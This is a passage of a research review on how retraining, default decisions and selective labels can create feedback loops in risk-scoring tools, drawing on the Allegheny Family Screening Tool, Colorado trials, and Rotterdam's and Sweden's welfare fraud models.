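The labels go wrong so quickly because honest applications that the model flags are recorded as fraud. In a month with 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, flagging 5% of the 9,900 honest ones adds 495 false frauds to the records and raises the recorded fraud rate from 1% to 5.95%. The next threshold allows the model to flag 5% of the applications still recorded as honest. If each model repeats the old flags and adds 5% of the remainder, the true share of honest people flagged rises from 5% to 9.8%, 14.3% and then 18.5%, while the bank's own tests continue to show 5%.

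The gap still tended to widen when the researchers set a separate threshold for each age group, because they had to choose the thresholds using the same false labels. Discarding older training data brought the apparent and true error rates closer together but increased the disparity between the groups.

A benefit office would avoid this loop if it properly investigated every flagged claim, because it would learn which flags were wrong. It would recreate the loop if it suspended payments because of a score and recorded those suspensions as fraud.

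### Newer simulations

Recent work covers parts of the loop but does not combine them for a social service. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) generated two sets of 30,000 child welfare records to examine analyses written by language models. In real data, the estimated chance of a new referral within six months is 30% if staff screen a case out and 20% if they screen it in. The artificial data keep the first figure but lower the second to 10%, which doubles the benefit of screening in from 10 to 20 percentage points. That choice would matter in a simulation with retraining, because if help lowers recorded risk more, more kinds of case fall below a fixed cutoff and lose that help.

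In *Scaling the Queue*, a housing study, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained software to route complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings. They warn that an algorithm trained naively on complaint records may amplify its predecessor's blind spots, and cite evidence that some neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others. For scaffold complaints, they trained on records from 2020 to 2024 and tested on records up to March 2026. A test on past records can't reproduce a loop, because the new routing decisions don't change which violations inspectors found. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) simulates outcomes for 2,317 people eligible for a US county's housing programme, but it does so to compare ways of learning whether housing helps.

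*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that learns about repayment only from people it approves, updates its policy repeatedly, and receives fewer applications from groups it often rejects. When the lender aimed for equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, 15–26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. It served nearly everyone when it aimed for equal wealth instead. A benefit office could lose eligible claimants in the same way, although a loan refusal and a fraud check affect people differently.

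### Why some gaps grow and others shrink

| Simulation | Retraining | Gap between groups | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, foster care | None | Grew for long stays as profiles became easier to separate | Investigators confirm a fixed share of whatever they receive |
| Scher and colleagues, group membership ignored | Every step | Mostly unchanged | The office can't see the skill on which the groups differ |
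| Scher and colleagues, group membership used | Every step | Shrank | More disadvantaged people receive the longer course |
| Zezulka and Genin, highest risk first | None | Shrank from 12 to 4 points | Places go to people with caring duties |
| Zezulka and Genin, middle risk first | None | Grew from 12 to 17 points | Many women score too high to qualify |
| Pombal and colleagues, bank fraud | Monthly, four rounds | Grew | The bank counts its own flags as fraud |

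Retraining alone doesn't determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. The job-seeker model is retrained far more often than the fraud model, yet its gap shrinks. A high-risk score brings useful help to a job seeker, but it gets a bank customer's account blocked. The labels also differ, because the employment office uses records of jobs that people actually found, while the bank uses its own suspicions.

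A larger initial bias didn't make the gap grow either. When the job-seeker model used group membership, the gap shrank more with biased employers than with unbiased ones in three of the four policies, although misclassification also rose. Capacity made the choice of policy matter more in the Swiss simulation, but Scher and colleagues leave it out, so helping one person never takes a place from another. They also assume that suitable jobs exist for anyone with enough skill, which would make training look more effective than it is in a weak economy.

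None of the social service simulations combines retraining, limited places and selective labels, although most hotlines face all three. Theory gives reason to expect problems under those conditions. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, warns that updating a model on claims it selected can lead to inconsistent learning, meaning that its estimates may never converge to the true values, however many claims it is trained on.

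### Applying a simulation to a real agency

A simulation can disprove a general claim. The job-seeker model shows that retraining on an unequal population need not increase inequality, and the fraud experiment shows that separate thresholds do not always keep error rates equal. Neither can be used to measure the size of a particular agency's feedback loop. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness, describes its method as "what-if" analysis. Its developers compared their conclusions with other analyses of the same systems, not with real outcomes, so any agreement could come from a shared false assumption.

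When run without the algorithm, the New York simulation produced monthly forecasts for 2018 that had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual numbers of Black and white children in care. But many of those children were already in care when the year began, and the federal data contain no screening decisions, so the forecasts could match just as well even if the assumed 70% and 10% rates were badly wrong.

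The simulated hotline and employment office always follow their algorithms, so both simulations probably exaggerate the influence of scores that staff can override, as supervisors in Allegheny County regularly do.

An agency could try a model in a few offices instead, but a pilot changes the data it produces. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a German job centre that tests a model in Bavaria before a national launch. In the worst case, people in the pilot behave as the model predicts, so it looks accurate, while the rest of the country responds in the opposite way. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong the model can then be, based on the size of the pilot and the share of its participants whose outcomes the predictions changed. The limits loosen as that share rises, so a pilot that changes many people's outcomes gives weaker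 guarantees about the national launch. The researchers illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017.

Some of the missing numbers can't come from existing records. The New York result depends on how many of the reports that screeners now close would lead to a placement if someone investigated them. The only way to find out is to investigate some of them.

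## Evidence from child protection hotlines

Staff in Allegheny County have used the AFST since August 2016, which is long enough for several rounds of retraining. Yet none of the main studies of the AFST, or of similar tools in other counties, examines a model retrained on decisions it had influenced. For most of these tools, this is because the developers trained them on referrals from 2010 to 2014, before any of the tools existed.

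The studies do provide evidence on the other two conditions for a loop. Scores can change which families an agency investigates, especially when a score comes with a default decision, and therefore which families get a label.

### Training data from before the tools

According to Allegheny County DHS, the version of the AFST that went live in 2016 combined two models built from nearly 77,000 referrals. One model predicted foster placement. The other predicted whether a child whom staff had screened out would be referred again within two years. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household.

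Version 2 replaced Version 1 at the end of November 2018. The methodology report from Allegheny County DHS describes 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral. The developers kept the 45,801 records of children whom staff had screened in, using 32,224 to train the model and 13,577 to test it. They followed outcomes until July 31, 2016, the day before Version 1 went live, so Version 2 could not have learned from any decision that Version 1 influenced.

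The developers could hardly have trained Version 2 on referrals that staff had screened with a score, because each referral needed two years of outcomes. A referral from August 2016, when scoring began, would not have had them until August 2018, three months before Version 2 launched. By August 2022, the developers could have used four years of such referrals.

Version 2 also dropped the model that predicted new referrals. The developers explain that its high scores could reflect custody disputes, and that racial disproportion is greatest at the referral stage. These are good reasons, but the change removed the only part of the tool that learned from closed calls. Version 2 did add the recorded allegation type as a predictor, so some of what a caller reported could now affect the score.

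Later versions of the model are harder to trace. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) records that the county re-estimated the model in July 2019, but doesn't give the years of the training data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the weights of the model in use in July 2021, and its 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes that model's scores as ranks against referrals from 2010 to 2014. The county was apparently still scoring families with a model built on pre-AFST data five years after the tool's launch.

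By early 2023 Allegheny County had moved to a newer version of the tool, and the auditors did not have its training data. The county DHS web page on the tool doesn't list the years that data covers. A retraining loop could have begun with that version, but these documents don't show whether it did.

Two other tools have also been trained only on old records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies a Colorado county where developers trained the model on about 500,000 child-referral records. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States, where the training set had 221,519 records.

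| Model | In use from | Years of the training referrals | Could it have learned from decisions made with a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFST Version 1 | August 2016 | 2010–2014 | No |
| AFST Version 2 | November 2018 | 2010–2014 | No |
| AFST as of July 2021 | July 2019 or later | Apparently 2010–2014 | Apparently not |
| AFST as of early 2023 | After July 2021 | Not stated | Possibly |
| Colorado trial county | November 2020 | 2010–2014 | No |
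| Western county | December 2021 | 2010–2014 | No |

The record loop, in which past investigations raise a family's score, can occur without retraining. The Colorado model may be prone to it. Grimon and Mills report that most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection, and 71% of the children in their sample had a family history of such involvement.

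### Defaults change whom staff investigate

Version 2 introduced default decisions for high and low scores. The high-risk default covered 24% of all referrals and the low-risk default 4%. Scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15% of children, but each referral takes the highest score in the household, so families with several children are more likely to trigger the high-risk default. In October 2019 the county widened the low-risk default from scores of 10 or less to scores of 12 or less, and lowered the minimum age of the children from 12 to seven.

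Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whom the county commissioned, compared discretionary calls from January 2015 to July 2016 with calls from October 2019 to October 2020. They applied the later model to the earlier calls so that the risk categories would match. These are their unadjusted figures, with the number of investigated children in brackets:

| Risk category | Screened in, 2015–16 | Screened in, 2019–20 | Investigated children removed within 180 days, 2015–16 | Investigated children removed within 180 days, 2019–20 |
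|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk default | 31% (1,215) | 19% (339) | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Low | 36% (1,691) | 27% (541) | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Medium | 47% (3,641) | 40% (1,822) | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| High | 52% (4,171) | 53% (2,882) | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| High-risk default | 51% (3,505) | 82% (4,185) | 12.4% | 9.3% |

After adjustment for age, race, earlier referrals and other differences, the estimated screen-in rate rose from 55.8% to 77.2% in the high-risk default category and fell from 33.0% to 25.5% in the low-risk one. It fell by between 1 and 5 percentage points in the three categories where screeners saw a score but no default, so the default seems to affect decisions more than the score itself.

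This comparison is weaker than it looks, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge, because the two periods are three years apart, the second includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county changed other rules in between. For example, from July 2019 staff had to investigate most new referrals about families who already had an open case, which probably accounts for part of the rise to 82%.

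Staff continued to override the defaults, as they had overridden mandatory screen-ins in the AFST's first months. In 2019–20 they closed calls without investigation for 18% of children in the high-risk default category and investigated 19% of those in the low-risk category. These overrides preserve positivity, but they provide few labels for low-risk children. Of the 339 low-risk children whom staff investigated, about nine left home within 180 days. A model retrained on that year alone would have very little data on such families.

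Children in the high-risk default category made up 25% of those investigated in the first period and 42% in the second, while the share from the two lowest categories fell from 20% to 9%. Some of this shift occurred because calls in the second period had higher scores on average.

The table also suggests that a retrained model would learn of a 3-percentage-point fall in removals among the highest-scoring children whom staff investigated. Among all the highest-scoring children, including those whom staff screened out, the evaluators' counts imply a smaller fall, from about 9.7% to 8.2%. So perhaps half of the 3-point drop occurred because the default led staff to investigate families whose calls they would once have closed. The rest could be due to the pandemic, changes in removal practice or help that worked.

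A model fitted to the newer records would therefore give these families lower scores. That might well be an improvement, since it would learn from 82% of them instead of 51%. Its estimates would be less reliable at the low end, where it would have fewer labels.

### Racial gaps before and after the AFST

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines whether the AFST changed how differently Black and White children were treated. The main analysis covers 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the AFST, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved a White child. After the launch, this gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points, or 65%, among referrals with the highest scores.

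The study also measured whether any child on the referral was removed from home within three months. For this outcome, it could use referrals that Pennsylvania requires to be investigated as a comparison group. The AFST reduced the racial gap in removals by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

The improvement in screening may not have lasted. Year by year, the overall screening gap dropped sharply when the AFST was introduced and then grew again, although the reduction among the highest scores persisted. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that cases in which staff closed a call and a child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. That measure still depends on the agency, because it misses a harmed child if nobody reports the family again.

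Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They built the AFST under contract, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data consulting company. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) still lists an earlier draft of their paper among "other independent studies". The county's 2024 research summary also relies on a draft. It reports an 83% reduction in the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals, while the published paper reports 65%.

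The county's second evaluation is less conclusive. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points after adjustment, but nearly doubled without it. Staff screened in 49.0% of Black children and 42.2% of White children in the first period, and 56.6% and 43.2% in the second.

The two results differ partly because the adjusted one compares Black and White children in the same risk category, which leaves out any gap that arises because one group gets higher scores. The ACLU's auditors found that the high-risk label would apply to 33% of Black households and 20% of others. The AFST may not have caused the doubling, however. The unadjusted figures include families with open cases, whom Rittenhouse and colleagues exclude, and they extend into the pandemic.

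Whether overrides help or harm depends on what they are compared with. Cheng and colleagues (2022), whose study the ACLU's auditors cite, compared actual decisions with those staff would have made by always following the AFST, and found that staff discretion reduced the racial gap in screening. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the AFST to work without staff. The two findings can both be true, because staff with the AFST may produce a smaller gap than staff did alone or than the AFST would alone.

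There is some evidence that staff notice bad scores. During the AFST's first year, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied that period and found, according to Allegheny County DHS's summary, that decisions followed the scores staff should have seen more closely than the ones on the screen. This is reassuring about gross errors, although the scores shown were generally close to the true ones and the fault affected few referrals. Staff would also find it harder to spot an error that a model had learned from its own past decisions, because the family's records would seem to support it.

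### Trials in other counties

The strongest evidence that a score can help children comes from the trial by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County, Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to one of two groups. The teams deciding on cases could see a score for only one of the groups. Each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams were free to ignore the score, and there was no default decision. They mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

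Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospitals record these outcomes, so the result doesn't depend on the agency judging its own decisions. The index result is less certain than the trial design suggests, because Grimon and Mills specified the six parts in advance but not how they would combine them.

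Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large in the group with scores, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Only 3.6% of the sample, about 170 children, were Black. The clearest result on race is that teams investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often when the score was available. The county's 2024 summary, which used the 2022 draft, reports a 50% reduction in the screening gap and a 56% reduction in the hospitalisation gap without these caveats.

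Vaithianathan's research centre built the Colorado tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments. Grimon and Mills, who work at other universities, registered the trial in advance and thank the centre for its support.

The way the score helped could make retraining harder. Teams did not investigate more often overall, or investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the model doesn't use. If so, their choice of whom to investigate came to depend more on information the model doesn't have. Labels from those decisions would then be less reliable for predicting outcomes in families whose calls the teams closed, even though the decisions were better.

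Haim and Vaithianathan used a different source of variation. In the western county they studied, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon because of a technical limitation. Using about 130,000 child-referral records from October 2020 to September 2023, they found small effects from seeing the scores, which faded over time and did not extend to higher-risk referrals. Even for low-risk referrals, the direction of the effect is unclear, because the abstract reports that teams screened in fewer of them, while one passage in the results describes an increase.

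Another limitation of the design is that the morning and afternoon teams may have already differed before the tool was launched. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. Haim and Vaithianathan can't check directly whether this difference existed earlier, because the older records don't show which meetings took place in the morning.

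Wildeman found that caseworkers seldom change a decision to match a score, which is consistent with fading effects. A feedback loop would be weak in a county where caseworkers act this way. In Allegheny County, the high-risk default appears to have had a larger and more lasting effect.

Some agencies use predictive models during investigations, after the hotline stage. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two studies of such models. Parker and colleagues (2022) found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while disparities fell in others. Eiermann (2024) examined 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased.

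Such tools have spread unevenly. The ACLU's auditors cite a 2021 count in which agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using them. In 2024 Allegheny County DHS listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the users. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using an algorithm and California abandoned its plans for one, partly over concerns about race. In papers from 2026, Wildeman writes that government agencies have widely adopted risk scores, while Grimon and Mills call the spread of algorithms into social policy slow.

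### The ACLU's audit and the county's defence

The ACLU's auditors ask how anyone can judge the AFST's accuracy when the outcome it predicts "is informed by the tool, creating a feedback loop". This is a fair worry for outcomes after August 2016, because the high-risk default causes more investigations, and an investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

The auditors did not observe such a loop, however. They worked mostly with referrals from 2010 to 2014, plus three months of scores from early 2021. Because investigators don't see the score, it can affect removals only by changing which families are investigated.

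Much of the audit concerns choices that matter with or without retraining. In a hypothetical family from the audit, the children score 5, 10 and 18, and the county's rules class the whole household as high-risk even though the alleged victim is the child who scores 5. The auditors also criticise predictors that families can't change, such as a past stay in jail. These keep a score high however long ago the events took place, though retraining could reduce their weight if they stopped predicting removals.

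The auditors wrote to the county twice in early 2023 and had received no comment on their findings by the time they published. In its 2024 research summary, the county defends the AFST in general terms, arguing that the tool has improved screening and reduced racial disparities, and that critics' concerns in one set of discussion groups did not appear justified. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes the wider dispute, in which supporters expect algorithms to reduce bias and opponents expect them to increase it because developers train them on records from a biased system.

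The two sides are partly answering different questions. The county's evidence compares decisions made with the AFST to those staff made before it, while the audit examines how the scores treat different families. Neither can show what happens when developers train a new version on decisions made with the old one.

### Data that would reveal a loop

The deployment studies compare decisions made with and without a given model's score. To detect a retraining loop, researchers would need to compare models. They could train one model on referrals that staff screened without a score and another of the same type on referrals screened with one, then score the same families with both. If the second model ranked some kinds of family lower than the first did, and outside evidence showed that their risk had not changed, a loop would be a plausible cause.

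Rittenhouse and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. They recalculated scores for referrals since January 2013 using a version from July 2019, which they call Version 3. (The ACLU's auditors use that name for a later model, from 2023.) The recalculated scores correlated strongly with those from Versions 1 and 2. But if all three versions were trained on referrals made before the AFST, their agreement can't show whether a loop exists.

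Any such comparison would also pick up changes unrelated to the scores. Until March 2019, Allegheny County automatically opened a case when an investigation reached its 60th day. After that, the default was not to open one. If a model used past case openings as a predictor, this change would alter its inputs even if the families themselves had not changed. In early 2019, the hotline also received hundreds of notices of truancy hearings, nearly all of which staff first screened in and later screened out.

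The compulsory investigations could help separate these causes. Staff investigate those calls whatever the score, so removals among them show how families and removal practices have changed. If the two models disagreed about a certain kind of family, but removal rates for similar families in compulsory investigations had stayed the same, the selection of discretionary calls would be the more likely explanation. This comparison would be rough, because about 64% of compulsory referrals allege physical maltreatment, compared with 9% of discretionary ones. The county also has almost no records of compulsory referrals from before 2015, which leaves only 19 months of records without a score.

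A control group that never sees scores would be better. The Colorado trial had one, but only about 2% of the 4,681 children (roughly 94 across both groups) entered foster care during the trial, far too few to fit two models with several hundred possible predictors. The county then made the tool available for everyone, which ended the comparison.

An agency could make later analysis possible by keeping these records:

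- the training years, predictors and weights of every version
- the version and score for each referral, and whether staff saw the score
- the default decision, the actual decision and the reason for any override
- the label for each child, with a separate code for children whom nobody investigated

Allegheny County already has part of this, because supervisors must give a written reason when they override the high-risk default. Those notes could show which facts staff relied on that the model lacked. Reasons for overriding the low-risk default would be just as informative, because those overrides supply the only labels from discretionary calls in that category. However, the original Version 2 rules did not require supervisors to approve these overrides.

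## Evidence from benefit fraud checks

Most child protection models have learned from referrals that staff screened before any score existed. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, however, retrained its welfare fraud model every year, and the training data came to include people whom earlier versions had picked out. Unlike child protection hotlines, some benefit offices also check people at random. The results of these checks show how common violations are among claimants in general, so they can reveal whether a model chose better than chance and whom it singled out.

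The fullest evidence comes from Rotterdam and from Sweden's social insurance agency. Journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the Rotterdam records and three years obtaining the Swedish ones.

| | Rotterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Welfare | Allowance for parents who stay home with a sick child |
| Checks that supplied the labels | Almost all prompted by suspicion at first; later also thematic, random and model-selected checks | The agency won't say |
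| Retrained on its own selections | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Random checks for comparison | Several samples, from 101 to about 1,000 people | 1,047 people in 2017 |
| Status | Stopped in 2021 | Suspended after the data protection authority intervened in 2025 |

### Rotterdam's training data

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a model that Rotterdam built with the consultancy Accenture and used between 2017 and 2021 to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some had to show bank statements, and inspectors visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes.

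Gemeente Rotterdam's draft report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), labels a past check as a violation if the city demanded money back, or ended or adjusted the benefit. The label doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes, because the records could not always establish intent.

Almost all past checks had followed a signal, such as a tip from the public or a report of undeclared income. As a result, half of the 25,926 people in the pilot model's training set had a violation, compared with 24.3% in an earlier random sample. If the city had checked someone several times, the developers chose early on to use the first check that found a violation, which probably raised the rate further.

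In a test on past checks, 90% of the 500 people whom an early version of the algorithm ranked highest had violations. The developers warned that this figure would not hold in practice. When the city tried the next version on current claimants, the rate among high scorers was 40%.

Suspicion-led checks can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. In an example from Braun and colleagues, women come to the city's attention mainly through tips, and tips uncover more violations than other methods do. Suppose checks after a tip find a violation 60% of the time, and thematic checks, which target a particular kind of household, find one 25% of the time. If 80% of the checks on women and 40% of those on men follow a tip, the recorded violation rates are 53% for women and 39% for men, even if women and men in general break the rules equally often.

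### How the model's selections came back as labels

The city added the results of a 2017 pilot to the next training set, including those for 151 people chosen by the model. These made up well under 1% of the data, but the share probably grew. The city told Braun and colleagues that until 2021 it had selected people through random samples, thematic studies and the model, and that results from all three went into the training data. The last version was trained on 12,707 checks, according to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. If those included two years of model-selected checks, at 1,000 a year, about a sixth of the training data came from people the model had selected.

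In 2021 members of parliament asked whether the algorithm was self-learning. The government's answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2021), repeated the city's reply that it was not, because training always involved a human step. Even if that is true, a feedback loop could still arise, because it needs only a new training set that contains cases the last version selected.

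Rotterdam therefore had every part of a retraining loop. Scores determined whom the city checked, the checks produced labels, and the city trained the next version of the model on those labels. The evidence doesn't show how much the loop changed the scores. Scoring the same people with successive versions would not isolate the loop's effect, because the city also changed the set of predictors four times.

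### What the random checks revealed

The 2017 pilot had a good design. The city drew one group at random from the 1,000 people with the highest scores and another from all welfare recipients. It mixed the two lists, and the inspectors didn't know who had come from which. Gemeente Rotterdam sets the results beside those of earlier selections:

| How the city chose people | Checks | Any violation | Benefit ended |
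|---|---|---|---|
| Model's high scores, 2017 pilot | 151 | 40.4% | 22.5% |
| Random, 2017 pilot | 101 | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Random, earlier sample | 771 | 24.3% | 12.6% |
| Men living alone | 3,957 | 27.2% | 18.8% |
| Men living in someone else's household | 2,401 | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Women living in someone else's household | 1,013 | 25.0% | 20.4% |

The model's group had more violations than the random group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The difference in benefits ended was significant (p < 0.01). The city had defined success as a higher rate of violations in the model's group, without requiring statistical significance, and concluded that the model worked.

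The rate for random checks was 24.3% in the earlier sample, 30.7% in the pilot and 16% in the first 1,000 or so checks of a later study in the south of the city. The developers suggest that inspectors may have changed how they decided cases. The model's lead would have been 16 percentage points instead of 10 if measured against the earlier sample. A fair comparison therefore needs random checks done by the same inspectors in the same months.

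The table also gives reason to doubt the household profiles that the city used before the model. The profiles led to more than 7,000 checks, which found violations barely more often than the earlier random sample did, although they ended more benefits.

A later internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Braun and colleagues, drawing on internal documents, report that random checks found violations 21% of the time. If "50% more accurate" refers to violations found per check, the model's rate would be about 32%, and roughly two-thirds of the people called in would have had no violation.

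The pilot also revealed an error that fraud records alone would not have shown. Of the people selected for the pilot, 8% of the high scorers seemed to have left welfare for work or study before a check could begin, compared with 3% of the random group. The developers suspected that frequent contact with the city often comes before a new job as well as before a fraud finding. The model had learned only the link to fraud findings, so it may have flagged people who were about to leave welfare anyway.

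### Old fraud files and missing young people

Everyone in the model's pilot group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of the random group. An entry could be a full investigation or just a report. For 88% of the high scorers, the records included a "negative" investigation, which seems to mean one that found nothing.

This is the record loop that Chouldechova and colleagues warned about in child protection, where one investigation makes the next more likely. Rotterdam's developers also warned that people would find it hard to escape suspicion, that groups the city had overlooked would stay overlooked, and that a self-reinforcing loop could develop. They suggested a separate model for people with no history of fraud, so that some checks would reach new people.

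The predictor may still have been useful, because people with an earlier entry seemed more likely to have a violation, whatever the earlier investigation had found. But the city had labels only for people it had checked, and it usually checked people because of a new signal.

Past checks can also corrupt the predictors. In the first data set, a home address outside Rotterdam, such as Breda or Suriname, strongly predicted a violation. The city would not have granted welfare to someone it knew lived elsewhere, so inspectors had almost certainly entered the true address after finding it. The developers wrote a script to reconstruct what the city had known just before each check. This removed the inspectors' findings from the predictors, but the data still came from the same selection of cases.

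The last version's training data had a different gap, a shortage of young people. Braun and colleagues calculate that about 880 of the 12,707 people should have been under 27, but only 52 were. Age was still the most important predictor, and younger people got higher scores. The shortage is puzzling because the pilot's high scorers were already about 13 years younger on average than the random group, so high scores should have led to more checks on young people and more labels for them. Either the city left most people under 27 off its lists for some other reason, or their results never reached the training set. In both cases, the model lacked the data that would normally correct scores that were too high.

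### Rotterdam's auditors and the city's response

In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in *gekleurde technologie* that the model could produce biased results and that the city had too few safeguards. For example, the model used low literacy, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background. The auditors also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. Gemeente.nu, a trade publication, reports the further criticism that the city had trained the model only on people it had re-examined, when data on all recipients would have been better. However, unchecked recipients have no label, so the practical alternative is to check a random sample.

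According to the city's account in the Tweede Kamer document, an earlier, more favorable internal audit found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias and had left out protected characteristics such as nationality. Yet when Braun and colleagues changed everyone's recorded language skills, those recorded as having poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as those recorded as having good Dutch. The researchers had no labels, so they couldn't test whether the model was wrong more often about one group than another.

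Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. It later told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, that it accepted their overall findings and that it was working on a replacement. Re-examinations continue. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024) describes them as check interviews and reports that 89% of those held in 2023 found the benefit lawful. The letter doesn't give the city's selection method, so the remaining 11% can't be compared with the earlier rates.

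### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed an allowance for looking after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the parents, and the agency selected the other 1,047 at random. The agency refused to release these data, but its supervisory body, ISF, provided them.

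| Comparison | How much more likely to be selected | How much more likely to be selected without having made a mistake | Mistakes among selected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.08 times as common among men |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times as common with a foreign background |
| No degree and a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times as common without a degree |
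| Income below and above the median | 3 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times as common below the median |

The third column adds less information than it seems to, because the model selected only about one in 200 of the 977,730 applicants. When so few people are selected, a group selected three times as often will nearly always have about three times the rate of mistaken selections.

The random sample is more informative. In it, women made no more mistakes than men, and among the people the model selected, women were slightly less likely than men to have made one. A higher error rate therefore doesn't explain why the model chose more women. But the sample had only about 460 men and 587 women. If around 20% of applications contain a mistake, chance could produce or hide a difference of up to about 5 percentage points.

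The evidence is more mixed for the other three groups. The model selected people in these groups more often, and those it selected were more likely to have made mistakes. Yet all three groups made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the people with mistakes in the random sample. Both can be true if the model is better at detecting the kinds of mistake these groups make. Mistakes by graduates or people on higher incomes would then go unnoticed more often, and a model retrained only on its own selections would have few examples of them to learn from.

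It is not known whether that happened, because the agency refused to say if it trained its models on random samples. The Swedish data are good evidence of unequal targeting, especially of women, but they don't establish a retraining loop.

ISF concluded in 2018 that the model failed to ensure equal treatment. The agency rejected this conclusion and later designed its own test. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed this step, because their share of the selections was half their share of the random sample. All the groups passed the second step, which compares each group's share of the selections with its share of the mistakes found. Lighthouse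 Reports calculated that the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass the first step.

The agency didn't dispute the analysis. It replied that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency has since stopped using the model, after an intervention by the data protection authority that began in June 2025.

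### What a random training sample leaves unsolved

If an office picks people for fraud checks by lottery, whether someone gets a label no longer depends on tips, household profiles or an earlier score. This removes the part of the loop that comes from selective labels.

Random checks help only if analysts keep those cases separate or give them the right weight. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advise offices to combine models with expert selection and random samples to avoid feedback loops. Rotterdam combined several methods, but its training data still had more than twice the violation rate of a random sample. Suppose a tenth of the training cases come from random checks with a 21% violation rate and the rest from suspicion-led checks with a 53% rate. The overall rate would be about 50%, and a model fitted to all the cases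 would learn mostly from the suspicion-led ones.

A lottery also leaves inspectors better at finding some kinds of violation than others. Rotterdam's developers note that the standard re-examination is less likely to uncover an undeclared partner, so random checks would miss a larger share of the violations in a group where that is the most common kind. Hiding the source of each case, as the pilot did, stops inspectors from searching harder because of a high score, but they may still do so when they see a long fraud file.

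Random selection also doesn't correct a poor definition of fraud. Caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for the Swedish allowance and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. They didn't investigate intent, but the agency classed every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. That rule made nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes fraudulent, or about 50 of every 1,000 applications. A threshold of four days would make just over 6% of those with mistakes fraudulent, or about 12 of every 1,000 applications.

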